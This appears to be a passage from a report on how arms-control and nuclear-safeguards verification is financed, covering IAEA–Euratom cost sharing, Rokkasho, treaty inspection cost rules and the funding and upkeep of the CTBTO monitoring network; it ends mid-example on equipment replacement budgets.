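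Ordinary power reactors show how this was meant to work. Each reactor needed a full inventory check once a year and three shorter visits in between, which a single inspector from either body could make. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove sealed surveillance cameras, fitted with devices to show where each camera had been, and staff of both bodies would review the recordings together in Luxembourg. The partnership covered 40 such reactors, so there were 120 short visits a year. If the two bodies split these visits evenly, each would make 60 trips a year instead of the 120 each would make if both attended every visit.

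The table shows the IAEA's inspector-days before and after the change, as Thorstensen and Chitumbo reported them in 1995. Mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel contains plutonium, so it needs closer inspection than ordinary uranium fuel.

| Where | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MOX fuel plant | 650 | 330 | The plant was no longer fully operating |
| Another MOX fuel plant | 410 | 290 | The IAEA expected 150 once new instruments were in place |
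| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | 3,000 | 1,200 | Two large facilities had shut down |

The German plant is the clearest case, with an 86 percent cut and no reported change in its operations. The overall fall of 1,800 days overstates the partnership's effect, because some of it came from the two shutdowns and some from the IAEA dropping inspections that its own criteria had never required, which it could have done without a partner.

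Thorstensen and Chitumbo measured the IAEA's savings in days rather than money. INFCIRC/193 defines a man-year of inspection as 300 days, so the 1,800 days saved equal six man-years. But inspectors also have to travel, prepare and write reports. If the IAEA's inspectors had about as many mission days as the OPCW's did in 2001 (86 each), 1,800 days would be the work of about 21 inspectors. The IAEA used the saved days elsewhere, including in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, so its members got more inspection for their money rather than a smaller bill.

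Euratom's effort remained large. In 1992 it spent almost 2,500 staff days on verification in Britain alone, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Nuclear Safety*. Britain has nuclear weapons, so those days were in addition to Euratom's work in the countries in the table. The Euratom treaty requires this work regardless of what the IAEA does.

### Why the IAEA needs its own evidence

The IAEA could save still more by accepting Euratom's results outright. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, ruled this out in June 1992, telling the Board of Governors that members would accept a genuine partnership but not one "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The agency still holds this position and describes its annual conclusions as "based on its own verification activities and findings" (IAEA, 2024).

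Safeguards are meant to reassure the rest of the world. Governments in Asia or the Middle East have no say in Euratom and little reason to trust its account of what happens to European plutonium. If the IAEA's Board has to declare that it can't verify a state's material, it also needs evidence that the state can't dismiss as another body's mistake.

This independence costs money even when someone else buys the equipment, because the IAEA has to authenticate data from a shared instrument, confirming that the data came from the right place and that nobody altered, removed or replaced them. Inspectors can put the electronics in an enclosure that reveals tampering, encrypt the signal, compare readings from neighbouring tanks, or take samples at short notice. They need this protection against a partner inspectorate in Europe and, in Japan, also against the company they are inspecting.

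### Splitting the bill at Rokkasho

After the European agreement, the IAEA listed sharing equipment and laboratories with national inspectorates as a possible further saving. It shared both on a large scale at Rokkasho in northern Japan, where Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) was building a plant to extract plutonium and uranium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan's existing plant at Tokai handled about 100 tonnes a year.

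*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL split the cost of the safeguards project. The three parties installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, many for joint use. Between 1988 and 1992, an expert forum funded largely by Japan had concluded that the IAEA should preferably have its own instruments, but might have to use the operator's if money and space were limited.

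Inspectors can use an operator's instrument by splitting its signal, so that one detector feeds both the plant's computers and their own. JNFL adopted this method after studying how to reduce installation and maintenance costs, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), by staff of JNFL and the nuclear company Orano.

Ehinger and Johnson found joint use of equipment "difficult and expensive". Most of the systems originally had few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. They concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, and recommended separate systems for all three parties wherever possible, but accepted that a crowded plant will always need some shared systems.

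The two accounts are compatible. Splitting a signal avoids the cost of buying and maintaining a second detector but adds the cost of authentication, so it saves money only if authentication costs less. That is more likely when engineers include authentication in the original design.

Sharing also requires rules about who sees the data and when. JNFL has to declare how much material it holds before it sees the IAEA's measurements, so that it can't adjust its declaration to match them.

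JNFL paid for at least one late correction. In the tank where it first measures dissolved fuel, sheaths around the measuring tubes trapped air bubbles and distorted the pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of time and money.

### One laboratory for both inspectorates

The case for sharing was stronger for the laboratory at Rokkasho. The IAEA and Japan have run it jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Chemists from the IAEA and from the Nuclear Material Control Center, which provides technical support for Japan's safeguards system, analyse the plant's samples there. The IAEA gets results sooner and ships fewer samples to its laboratory in Austria, while JNFL has less packing and paperwork. To guard against switched samples, the IAEA installed a system that tracks its vials to the sampling point and back.

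The drawback is that both inspectorates depend on the same building. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a 2023 paper by Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai of JNFL, explains that sending the samples elsewhere would not be practical if the laboratory had to close while the plant was running. The laboratory is also a continuing expense, and the plant it serves is still unfinished. The industry association JAIF reports that Japan's power companies have lent JNFL about 120 staff to help complete the plant.

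JNFL is also building a MOX fuel plant next door, known as J-MOX, where the partners have tried to apply these lessons. The IAEA, the Japanese government or JNFL owns and maintains each piece of safeguards equipment, and all three hire their own contractors. *J-MOX Project* (by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, including staff from all three) explains that the IAEA must still take part in every step for shared equipment, from design and procurement to testing and maintenance. A joint committee set up in 2006 approves the requirements, designs and test results before work moves on. So when JNFL buys a detector, the IAEA saves the purchase price but still has to pay engineers to review it.

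The IAEA's costs also depend on JNFL's schedule. The IAEA first estimated its costs for a plant opening in 2012. After the Fukushima accident, work on the main building stopped until 2022, and JAIF now gives fiscal year 2027 as the target for completion. The IAEA has had to redo its spending plans, and any further delay means paying its project staff for longer.

### Are the members checking themselves?

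Euratom belongs to the states it inspects. Friendly governments might not want to embarrass one another, or might give their shared inspectorate weak powers from the start. In a doctoral thesis, Ozga (2001) found that, to protect their sovereignty, states negotiating regional nuclear bodies set aside controls they considered desirable.

The objection is more serious for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), whose only members, Argentina and Brazil, inspect each other. As neighbours, they have good reason to watch each other closely, but if they agreed to overlook something, no other member could object. The IAEA therefore works with ABACC much as it does with Euratom. According to NTI, the IAEA and ABACC try not to duplicate work, but the IAEA makes its own measurements and each agency draws its own conclusions.

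Brazil would let ABACC, the inspectorate it shares with Argentina, replace some of the IAEA's work. Hiroshima for Peace notes that Brazil argues ABACC is a substitute for the Additional Protocol. But inspections by a neighbour don't give the IAEA the wider access it gets under the protocol. Accepting Brazil's argument would save money because the IAEA would collect less evidence of its own.

The IAEA's partner inspectorate in Japan belongs to the state whose compliance the IAEA has to verify. Ehinger and Johnson warn that a state could use its knowledge of shared systems to help an operator defeat them. The IAEA's partner in Europe answers to several governments, which would make such a scheme harder to organise.

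How much independence the IAEA loses depends on whether it can check its partner's work afterwards. Suppose that Euratom takes samples and reports the results, and that the IAEA then picks a quarter of the samples at random to analyse again. If someone had falsified eight results, the chance of the IAEA picking at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

The IAEA would do a quarter of the laboratory work and would probably still catch the fraud. This works only if the samples stay sealed and nobody knows in advance which ones the IAEA will choose. It doesn't work for an inspector's visual observations, because nobody can repeat them later.

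By this test, the 1992 savings were mostly worthwhile. Euratom's inspectors took over trips to reactors, and sealed cameras left a record that the IAEA could review. Joint use at Rokkasho was a worse bargain because the partners chose it partly to save money but then spent heavily on making the data trustworthy.

Such savings are available only where a capable second inspectorate already exists, and few states would set one up to save the IAEA money. *Human and Financial Resources*, from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, lists a staff of 160 and an annual budget of $30 million. This budget is more than twice what Japan pays towards the IAEA's safeguards in 2026.

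## When the inspecting or requesting state pays

Under their arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each employed their own inspectors and sent them to the other's bases and factories, rather than creating a joint agency as Argentina and Brazil did. Two treaties with more members, on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights, follow the same model. None of these treaties needs a large shared budget, so the negotiators mainly had to decide who would pay the inspectors' expenses in the host country.

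### Cost rules in five treaties

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. START (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE (1990), limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. Open Skies lets members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory to build trust between their militaries (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Treaty on Open Skies*, 2017).

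| Treaty | Inspecting state pays for | Inspected state pays for or provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Aircraft fuel and servicing; the whole stay of resident monitors | Meals, lodging and transport on short visits; aircraft parking and guards | Ended in 2019 |
| START | Aircraft fuel and airport services; most costs of resident monitors | Meals, lodging, transport and medical care on short visits; aircraft parking and guards | Expired in 2009 |
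| New START | Aircraft servicing | Meals, lodging and vehicles | Expired in February 2026 |
| CFE | Fuel and servicing for its transport; its own land vehicles; any extras it requests | Everything else between arrival and departure | Formally in force, but Russia has left and NATO members have suspended it |
| Open Skies | Travel, fuel, film, and meals and lodging up to a daily limit | Its own staff; airport and air traffic services; emergency medical care | Operating without the United States and Russia |

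In all five, the inspecting government also pays its inspectors' salaries, and the host pays its escorts.

The INF inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the host to provide meals, lodging and transport, and charges the inspecting state only for resident monitors. It doesn't specify who pays for short visits, but presumably the host did. START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, also available from the Federation, made this explicit. Under New START, according to NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host had to supply hotel-type rooms where the inspectors landed, while the commander of the inspection plane paid for its servicing. CFE hosts had to give inspectors three meals a day, "one of which should be hot".

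Resident monitors were a much larger burden than short-visit teams. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the gates of a missile factory, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in the Urals. Thirty residents need 10,950 person-days of board and lodging a year. A short-visit team under the INF Treaty had at most ten members, so a three-day visit needed at most 30. Hosting the resident monitors for a year therefore took as much board and lodging as 365 three-day visits by full teams, which is a good reason to charge the side that wanted the monitors there.

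Under START, when American monitors lived at a Russian factory, Russia provided their housing and the United States paid for it, along with their meals, utilities and transport from the airport. Russia paid for medical care at the site. If an American cargo plane flew directly to an airport near the factory, Russia could put a navigator and a radio operator on board, and the United States paid for their travel, hotel and meals.

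Open Skies is the exception on short visits, because visitors pay for their own meals and lodging. The members' decision on costs, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen*, 2002), limits this charge to 75 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) per person per day and ties the price of fuel to the cheapest commercial rate at Cologne Airport. The members added that charging for meals and lodging set no precedent for other arms control agreements.

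### Why equal numbers keep the rules simple

When each government pays its own inspectors, the governments don't have to agree on the price of an inspector-day, which the OPCW's members took more than a year to do. How they divide the remaining costs also matters little if each side inspects the other about equally often.

Suppose, for illustration, that an inspection costs the inspecting government €60,000 for salaries, flights and equipment, and that meals, hotels and local transport cost another €20,000. The table shows what two countries, A and B, would spend in a year.

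| Inspections in a year | Country | If the host pays local costs | If the inspecting state pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes 10, B makes 10 | A | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| | B | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| A makes 15, B makes 5 | A | €1,000,000 | €1,200,000 |
| | B | €600,000 | €400,000 |

With ten inspections each, both rules produce the same bill. With fifteen and five, the choice of rule moves €200,000 from one country to the other:

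(15 − 5) × €20,000 = €200,000

If the host pays, B spends €300,000 hosting A's inspectors and has no say in how often they come. Treaties usually protect the host with a quota. START allowed ten inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles, with no more than two at any one base, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A quota limits the host's costs, and both sides know the limit when they sign. A US–China arrangement on AI could work the same way if both countries had a similar number of data centres to inspect.

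The costs of equal numbers of inspections don't cancel out exactly if hotels and fuel are more expensive in one country. START's negotiators avoided that problem by comparing services instead of prices. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002), the two sides exchanged lists every three months of the goods and services each had provided at the other's expense. If those in a category were "comparable in quantity and quality", each side signed a certificate saying so and neither paid the other. Otherwise the side that had spent less paid the difference.

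The parties fixed some prices in advance. A flight taking monitors from their point of entry to the factory cost $15,000, and a cargo delivery flight cost $36,000. The parties agreed to charge nothing for copying a tape of missile test data. If Russia provided twelve monitor flights in half a year and the United States provided eight, the United States owed Russia $60,000 for the four extra flights.

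### When the numbers were unequal

The INF Treaty was no longer symmetrical after the Soviet Union collapsed. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan each had one INF site, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research project. American inspectors visited both sites before they were eliminated, and afterwards neither country took part in inspections. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine agreed among themselves how to divide the inspections in the United States.

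CFE negotiators expected states that had to destroy many tanks and guns to receive many more inspectors than usual while they did so, and wrote a formula for dividing the cost. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Distribution of Costs of Inspections Between or Among States Parties* (1991), the host bore the cost up to a threshold of seven days for every reporting period at every destruction site. Beyond that, it could charge 50 ECU per inspector-day.

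For example, a country with three destruction sites, each with four reporting periods, has a threshold of 7 × 12 = 84 days. If foreign teams of five are present for 100 days, they exceed it by 16 days, or 80 inspector-days, and the host can charge 4,000 ECU, at 50 ECU each. This is one reading of the text, which measures the threshold in days but the charge in inspector-days. The inspecting states share the charge in proportion to their inspector-days, so a country that supplied 60 percent of them pays 2,400 ECU. A year later the Open Skies members set their own limit for board and lodging at 75 ECU a day, which suggests that 50 ECU did not always cover the host's costs.

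The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* reports that the United States planned nine flights in the treaty's first year, one of them jointly with Canada, and expected only four over its own territory. If each flight brought 25 people for four days at the full rate of 75 ECU per person per day, board and lodging would cost 7,500 ECU per flight. The United States would pay 67,500 ECU for its nine flights and receive 30,000 ECU for the four over its territory, a net cost of 37,500 ECU.

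That is tiny compared with the cost of running a suitable aircraft, which doesn't appear in the accounts between states. Some senators worried that equipping and operating the American planes would cost more than the flights were worth. According to the OSCE, the European security organisation, most members have no suitable aircraft and use another member's. The owner may charge a "fair and reasonable" price. A host can also require visitors to use its own plane, but then it can charge them only for fuel, film and similar supplies, so it bears the cost of the crew and the wear on the aircraft.

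### Charging for an abusive request

A government can use its START or Open Skies quota without accusing another state of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty let a state request an inspection if it suspects another of a violation. All members normally share the cost of these inspections through their assessed contributions, but both treaties allow an exception for requests made in bad faith.

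Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it, by a three-quarters vote of all its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the inspection goes ahead, the Council reviews the report and considers, among other things, whether the requesting state abused its right. If so, paragraph 23 requires the Council to examine whether that state should bear any of the costs. The convention doesn't define abuse, set an amount or oblige the Council to charge anything.

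Article IV of the test ban treaty makes an inspection harder to start. At least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's own Executive Council have to approve the request, within 96 hours. If they reject it as frivolous or abusive, or later end the inspection for that reason, paragraph 67 lists three penalties they may impose:

- The requesting state pays for the preparations that the organisation's staff have made.
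- It loses the right to request inspections for a time.
- It loses the right to serve on the Council for a time.

No state can incur these penalties yet, because the treaty is not in force. The chemical weapons rule has applied since 1997, but no member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so no state is known to have been charged under it.

This record has several possible explanations. The possible charge may have deterred all states from requesting inspections, whether or not their suspicions were honest. But governments have stronger reasons to hesitate. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it got its evidence, it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return.

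Money also probably had little to do with it, at least for large states, given the likely sums. If a challenge inspection cost ten times the OPCW's 2026 average for an industrial inspection, the bill would be about €1.6 million, less than a tenth of what the United States owes the OPCW in a year. A bill of that size would hardly deter a government willing to make a false accusation against a rival.

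The risk of a €1.6 million charge might deter a small state. A member on the lowest UN rate, 0.001 percent, contributes roughly €800 a year to the OPCW, so the charge would equal about 2,000 years of contributions. Even a 5 percent chance of having to pay it would mean an expected cost of €80,000. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on a state's wealth. The charge depends on the state's honesty only if the Council judges it well.

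Honest requesters have some protection. Under Article IX, the Council considers whether a state abused its right to request an inspection separately from whether there was a violation, so a state that turns out to be wrong has not necessarily abused that right. Charging a requester for the inspection would probably also need the two-thirds majority that the Council normally requires on matters of substance, or 28 of its 41 members. A state with many allies is therefore unlikely to be charged, whatever its motives, while a small country that accuses a powerful one can be less confident.

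Open Skies has a cost rule that relies less on judging motives. Before an observation flight, the host can ask for a demonstration flight to check the visitors' aircraft and sensors. The host pays for the fuel unless the check leads to the cancellation of the observation flight, in which case the visitors pay. This works because the question is technical and can be answered the same day. A challenge inspection is often less conclusive, since finding no weapons may mean that there were none or that someone moved them in time.

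Suspending a state's right to request inspections, as the test ban treaty allows, would be a better deterrent than a fine because a rich state can't pay to keep making accusations. But the state might discover a real violation during the suspension and have to persuade another government to request an inspection.

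## Building the nuclear test monitoring network

Most of the test ban treaty's monitoring stations are already working, although no treaty in force required countries to pay for them. Around 2015 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, told the news agency IPS that the world's nations had "invested about one billion dollars" in the network.

### Paying before the treaty is in force

The signatories solved this problem by founding a separate organisation. In November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, they adopted the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The resolution gave the Preparatory Commission, still the CTBTO's formal name, a legal basis to hire staff, approve budgets and collect contributions while states were still ratifying the treaty. According to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked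 Questions (FAQs)*, the signatories pay on the United Nations scale, which the treaty also prescribes for the permanent organisation.

Nobody expected the arrangement to last. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the organisation's first head, recalls in a history published by the CTBTO (2013) that in 1996 "entry into force was only a couple of years away". The treaty provides for deducting members' payments to the Preparatory Commission from their later contributions "in an appropriate way". That would have been manageable after two or three years, but the regular budgets for 2005 to 2012 alone equal almost seven years of the current budget. Deducting the full amount immediately would leave the permanent organisation with no income for years.

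An annual budget suits salaries better than construction, because a station can take several years to build and the host government can delay the work at any point. The members therefore created a Capital Investment Fund, which can hold money for a station over several years. The fund supplied $23.5 million, or 15 percent, of the $158 million the organisation spent in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

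For most of its history the organisation collected its contributions fairly reliably, apart from a period of austerity in 2007 and 2008. But by the end of 2025 it had received about 84 percent of that year's contributions, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier, and only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. The unpaid contributions come to roughly $13 million plus €10 million, as the CTBTO budgets in both currencies.

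### What the billion covers

Zerbo did not say what his figure included or which years it covered. It can't be everything that members had paid by then. The regular budgets for 2005 to 2012 add up to $939 million. Two more years at the 2012 level bring the total to about $1.2 billion, even without the years before 2005, when the organisation already employed more than 250 people and was building stations around the world.

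Those budgets covered the stations, the data centre in Vienna, the satellite links, preparations for on-site inspections, and the legal and administrative staff. In March 2012 the data centre's division had 68 professional staff, while the division responsible for the stations had 36. The billion-dollar figure is most plausibly a rough estimate of the cost of building the monitoring system between 1997 and about 2015, including the data centre and communications but not most of the running costs.

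### Which stations the organisation pays for

Article IV of the treaty divides the 321 monitoring stations into two classes. The CTBTO pays for 201 of them: 50 primary seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound (infrasound), and 11 that detect explosions in the oceans. The other 120 are auxiliary seismic stations, which supply data when the CTBTO requests it, whereas primary seismic stations send data continuously.

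The table follows the treaty text in the Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, the Dutch treaty series.

| Cost | The 201 other stations | The 120 auxiliary seismic stations |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new station | CTBTO, unless the host chooses to pay | CTBTO if no suitable station exists, unless the host chooses to pay |
| Upgrading an existing station | CTBTO, unless the host chooses to pay | CTBTO, unless the host chooses to pay |
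| Routine operation, maintenance and physical security | CTBTO | Host |
| Sending data to Vienna | CTBTO | CTBTO |
| Authenticating the data | CTBTO | CTBTO |

The network's 16 supporting laboratories work under contract and charge for each analysis. Members receive the data centre's standard reports free but pay for anything extra they request. A country can offer data from a national station outside the network, but it has to pay for certification.

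The rule on auxiliary stations makes sense if a country already runs a seismic station to study earthquakes. The country would be paying the staff and the electricity bill anyway, and the CTBTO adds only what the treaty requires. Many auxiliary stations began this way. By the end of 1999, 29 of them already met the technical requirements or came close, compared with three infrasound stations and no hydroacoustic ones. In a country without such a station, the CTBTO pays to build one, and the host then has to find the money to run it. Several developing countries have struggled to do so.

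### Credit for hosts that build their own

A host that pays for building or upgrading a station can get the money back as a reduction in its assessed contribution. The credit doesn't cover running costs and can't exceed half of the host's contribution in any year, but the host can spread it over several years or, with the Executive Council's agreement, share it with another member. In practice, a host's contribution has fallen in the year after the CTBTO certified the station.

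The cap matters much more to small contributors. Suppose that a station costs $1 million, a round number chosen for convenience, and that the annual budget is $139 million, as in 2026. A member with a 5 percent share owes about $7 million, so it can recover the whole cost in the first year. A member with a 0.01 percent share owes about $13,900 and can deduct at most $6,950 a year:

$1,000,000 ÷ $6,950 ≈ 144 years

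A small host would do better to let the CTBTO pay from the start. The credit was designed for larger contributors. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty from an American perspective, explains that the provision would keep the United States from paying more than its fair share. The provision would also make it easier for other governments to accept American involvement in installing and operating sensors that the United States wanted for its own purposes.

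### From site survey to operation

In 1999 the CTBTO surveyed a site at Kavieng, on the island of New Ireland in Papua New Guinea, for a station that would sample the air for radioactive particles. CTBTO staff were still visiting the station in 2025 to keep it running. A station like this goes through five stages.

The treaty lists a location for each station, but many of the coordinates were wrong, and the members have to approve any change. The CTBTO also needs the host government's consent before its staff can start work. It sent draft facility agreements to 66 governments early on, but soon found that negotiating them would take too long, so it began work under temporary exchanges of diplomatic notes. While it is seeking these permissions, the CTBTO owns nothing at the site.

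In a survey, specialists visit the site to determine what equipment and construction the station needs. The CTBTO planned 32 surveys for 1997, a plan it later called "ambitious and optimistic". By the end of 1999 it had completed or dispensed with 196 surveys.

The CTBTO normally pays for the building work and the instruments. Under the treaty, the host, or another state that takes responsibility for the station, owns the finished facility. The treaty has no separate rule for the land, so a survey or construction contract does not give the CTBTO title to the land. Until the treaty is in force, the details depend on the CTBTO's agreement with the host.

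**Certification.** The CTBTO tests whether a station meets its technical and performance requirements. A station that passes becomes an official part of the network, but its owner does not change.

**Operation.** A local operator runs the station, usually under a contract with the CTBTO if the station is one of the 201. The host must let CTBTO staff in to check the equipment and communication links, and must agree to any changes needed to meet the requirements. The station sends its data to Vienna either directly or through a national data centre. Under the treaty, every member is entitled to all the data, raw and processed, so the host can't claim exclusive use, though the treaty doesn't name an owner.

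Because the host owns the instruments, the CTBTO faces the same difficulty as the IAEA did at Rokkasho, where inspectors relied partly on equipment the agency did not own. The CTBTO uses digital signatures to show that the data come from the station and that nobody has altered them. It started work on authentication in 1997, before it had built most of the network, and so avoided much of the expensive retrofitting that Rokkasho needed.

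### Ocean stations and ordinary seismic stations

Zerbo's billion dollars works out to about $3.3 million for each of the roughly 300 facilities that existed at the time. That figure includes each facility's share of the data centre and communications, so the stations themselves cost less on average. Costs also varied widely between types of station.

The cheapest case is an auxiliary seismic station that already exists. The site has power, a building and trained staff, so the CTBTO may need to provide only a better instrument, authentication equipment and a data link.

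A remote hydrophone station, used to detect underwater explosions, must cost many times as much as an auxiliary seismic station on land, which needs no ship or submarine cable. The hydrophone station's sensors sit in the sea off an island, and a cable connects them to a recording facility on shore. In 2000, the CTBTO needed a ship to survey the site of the station at the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean. Repairs are also major operations. To mend a cable at Diego Garcia, also in the Indian Ocean, the CTBTO had to test the shore end, order new cable, check that a candidate ship was suitable and schedule the mission for 2026.

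Six of the network's eleven hydroacoustic stations use hydrophones. The other five are simpler, because they stand on land and pick up the vibrations that underwater sound produces when it reaches the shore. Sound travels very far in the oceans, so a few expensive stations can cover a huge area.

### Why 30 facilities are still missing

At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 facilities. In July 2026 the CTBTO said that over 90 percent were in operation, which is consistent with those figures. Fewer may be sending data on any given day, because certified stations break down. The table shows the status of the stations.

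| Station type | Planned | Certified | Installed but not certified | Under construction or contract negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 321 | 293 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

Lack of money is probably not the main reason for the gaps. The hydroacoustic network, which includes some of the hardest stations to build, is complete, while work has not begun on three auxiliary seismic stations.

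Politics is a more likely explanation. The CTBTO blamed the slow start partly on political difficulties, and noted in 2013 that its first plans had included stations in countries that still had not signed the treaty. Non-signatories don't belong to the Preparatory Commission and have no duty to admit a survey team. In the early years, some signatories also temporarily delayed upgrades to primary seismic stations by failing to authorise them.

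Seven of the eight stations that are installed but not certified are auxiliary seismic stations, the only type whose hosts pay the running costs. Some hosts may be reluctant to take on a station that meets the CTBTO's standards because they would then have to maintain it. But seven stations is a small sample, and technical faults could also be responsible.

Progress has become very slow. In 2025 the CTBTO certified one new station, an infrasound station in China, and began building another. At that pace, certifying the remaining 28 stations would take almost three decades.

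### What hosts gain and what they can withhold

A host gets scientific equipment that it may not have been able to afford, along with training for its operators. If the station is one of the 201, the CTBTO also pays to run it. Every signatory has access to the data, including those without stations. Since 2022, the CTBTO has given 19 signatories computer equipment for receiving and analysing data. By the end of 2025, it also had agreements with 22 countries to supply data for tsunami warnings. A country on the lowest UN rate pays about $1,400 a year for all this, whether or not it has a station.

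In return, hosts have to give the CTBTO access, but many have no legal agreement in force that covers this. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed a facility agreement or similar arrangement and 42 have one in force. These agreements exempt the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties. Without one, equipment can get stuck at the border or cost more to import. In 2025 the CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host states, so even short delays add up. The CTBTO's provisional status has also made it harder in some countries to reclaim taxes and obtain licences for its communication links, which slowed construction and made it more expensive.

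A host could also shut its station down. The treaty forbids members to interfere with the network, but that rule isn't yet in force. If a station fails permanently, the CTBTO can arrange temporary cover only with the agreement of the states affected. It also couldn't simply take back instruments that belong to the host. Keeping ownership would give the CTBTO something to recover, but it would still need the host's permission to use the instruments.

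So far the bargain has survived serious political disputes. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, but in 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and worked on replacing equipment at three of the country's stations. China and the United States also host stations, though neither has ratified the treaty. Their governments can value the data and the ability to watch one another without accepting a permanent legal ban on testing.

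The size of the network limits what any one host could hide by closing a station. When North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations detected it. The system had also detected North Korea's first test in 2006, when only about 60 percent of the network was ready. Fewer stations would detect a smaller explosion in a region with little coverage, so losing one host's station there could matter much more.

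## Maintaining and replacing monitoring equipment

With more than 90 percent of the test ban network in place, the CTBTO spends much of its effort on keeping stations working. Some costs, such as operators' wages and satellite links, are similar every year and easy to predict. Replacement is harder to budget for because stations built at about the same time wear out at about the same time.

### The yearly costs

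By mid-2025 the CTBTO had operating and maintenance contracts for 170 certified stations and noble gas systems, which detect radioactive gases from explosions. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 141 stations follow standard maintenance plans, which help keep these contracts reasonably priced.

Over 130 stations needed on-site or remote maintenance or technical help in 2025. The CTBTO also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were not working or were likely to fail. Every year it calibrates its seismic and infrasound stations with the operators' help, and tests its laboratories' accuracy.

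A contractor runs the communications network and has to keep it available 99.5 percent of the time. In 2025 availability was 96.6 percent, mainly because of long power cuts and maintenance work at some stations. Excluding those stations, it was 99.6 percent, so a better communications contract would have made little difference. The network is in its third generation, and the CTBTO is preparing to buy the fourth.

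Computers and cybersecurity can cost as much as the instruments. The IAEA expects to need €96.7 million for IT infrastructure and information security in 2026–2035, and €93.2 million to replace major safeguards equipment.

Auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts pay for their upkeep, delivered 84.1 percent of their data in 2024, the lowest figure in the network. Infrasound stations, which the CTBTO pays for, delivered 97.5 percent. Who pays can't fully explain the difference, because the CTBTO also pays for the hydroacoustic stations, which delivered only 84.5 percent. There are only eleven hydroacoustic stations, so one broken cable can lower their average.

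Hosts struggle most with upkeep in developing countries where the station doesn't belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for such stations. In 2025 two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations, and the CTBTO bought new equipment for five others.

### How much to set aside for replacement

A simple formula gives the average amount an organisation needs each year:

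annual replacement need = sum over equipment types of (replacement value ÷ working life)

Replacement value means today's price, including delivery and installation. The table applies the formula to an imaginary station.

| Equipment | Replacement value | Working life | Annual need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | €200,000 | 20 years | €10,000 |
| Computers and authentication devices | €60,000 | 6 years | €10,000 |
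| Communications link | €40,000 | 8 years | €5,000 |
| Batteries and power supply | €50,000 | 10 years | €5,000 |
| Buildings and underground vaults | €400,000 | 40 years | €10,000 |
| Total | €750,000 | | €40,000 |

The computers make up 8 percent of the station's value but a quarter of the €40,000 it needs each year. If they lasted three years instead of six, the annual total would rise to €50,000. (Monitoring devices built into AI chips would face similarly short replacement cycles.) Inflation of 2 percent a year would also raise the €40,000 to about €48,800 after ten years, which a budget frozen in cash terms couldn't cover.

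The CTBTO's planners use a more detailed version of this approach. *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs* describes how they treat each station as a set of subsystems and use risk analysis to work out what it will need. They estimate how long equipment will last from manufacturers' figures, operators' experience and 20 years of failure records.

### When stations of the same age fail together

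The formula gives an average, but actual bills can be far from it. Suppose that an organisation builds 90 stations in three years, 30 a year, and that each has €300,000 of equipment with a working life of 15 years. The average need is:

90 × €300,000 ÷ 15 = €1.8 million a year

The organisation needs no money for replacements in the first 15 years, then €9 million a year for three years. The table shows what happens if it has saved nothing and gets only the average of €1.8 million a year, enough to replace six stations annually.

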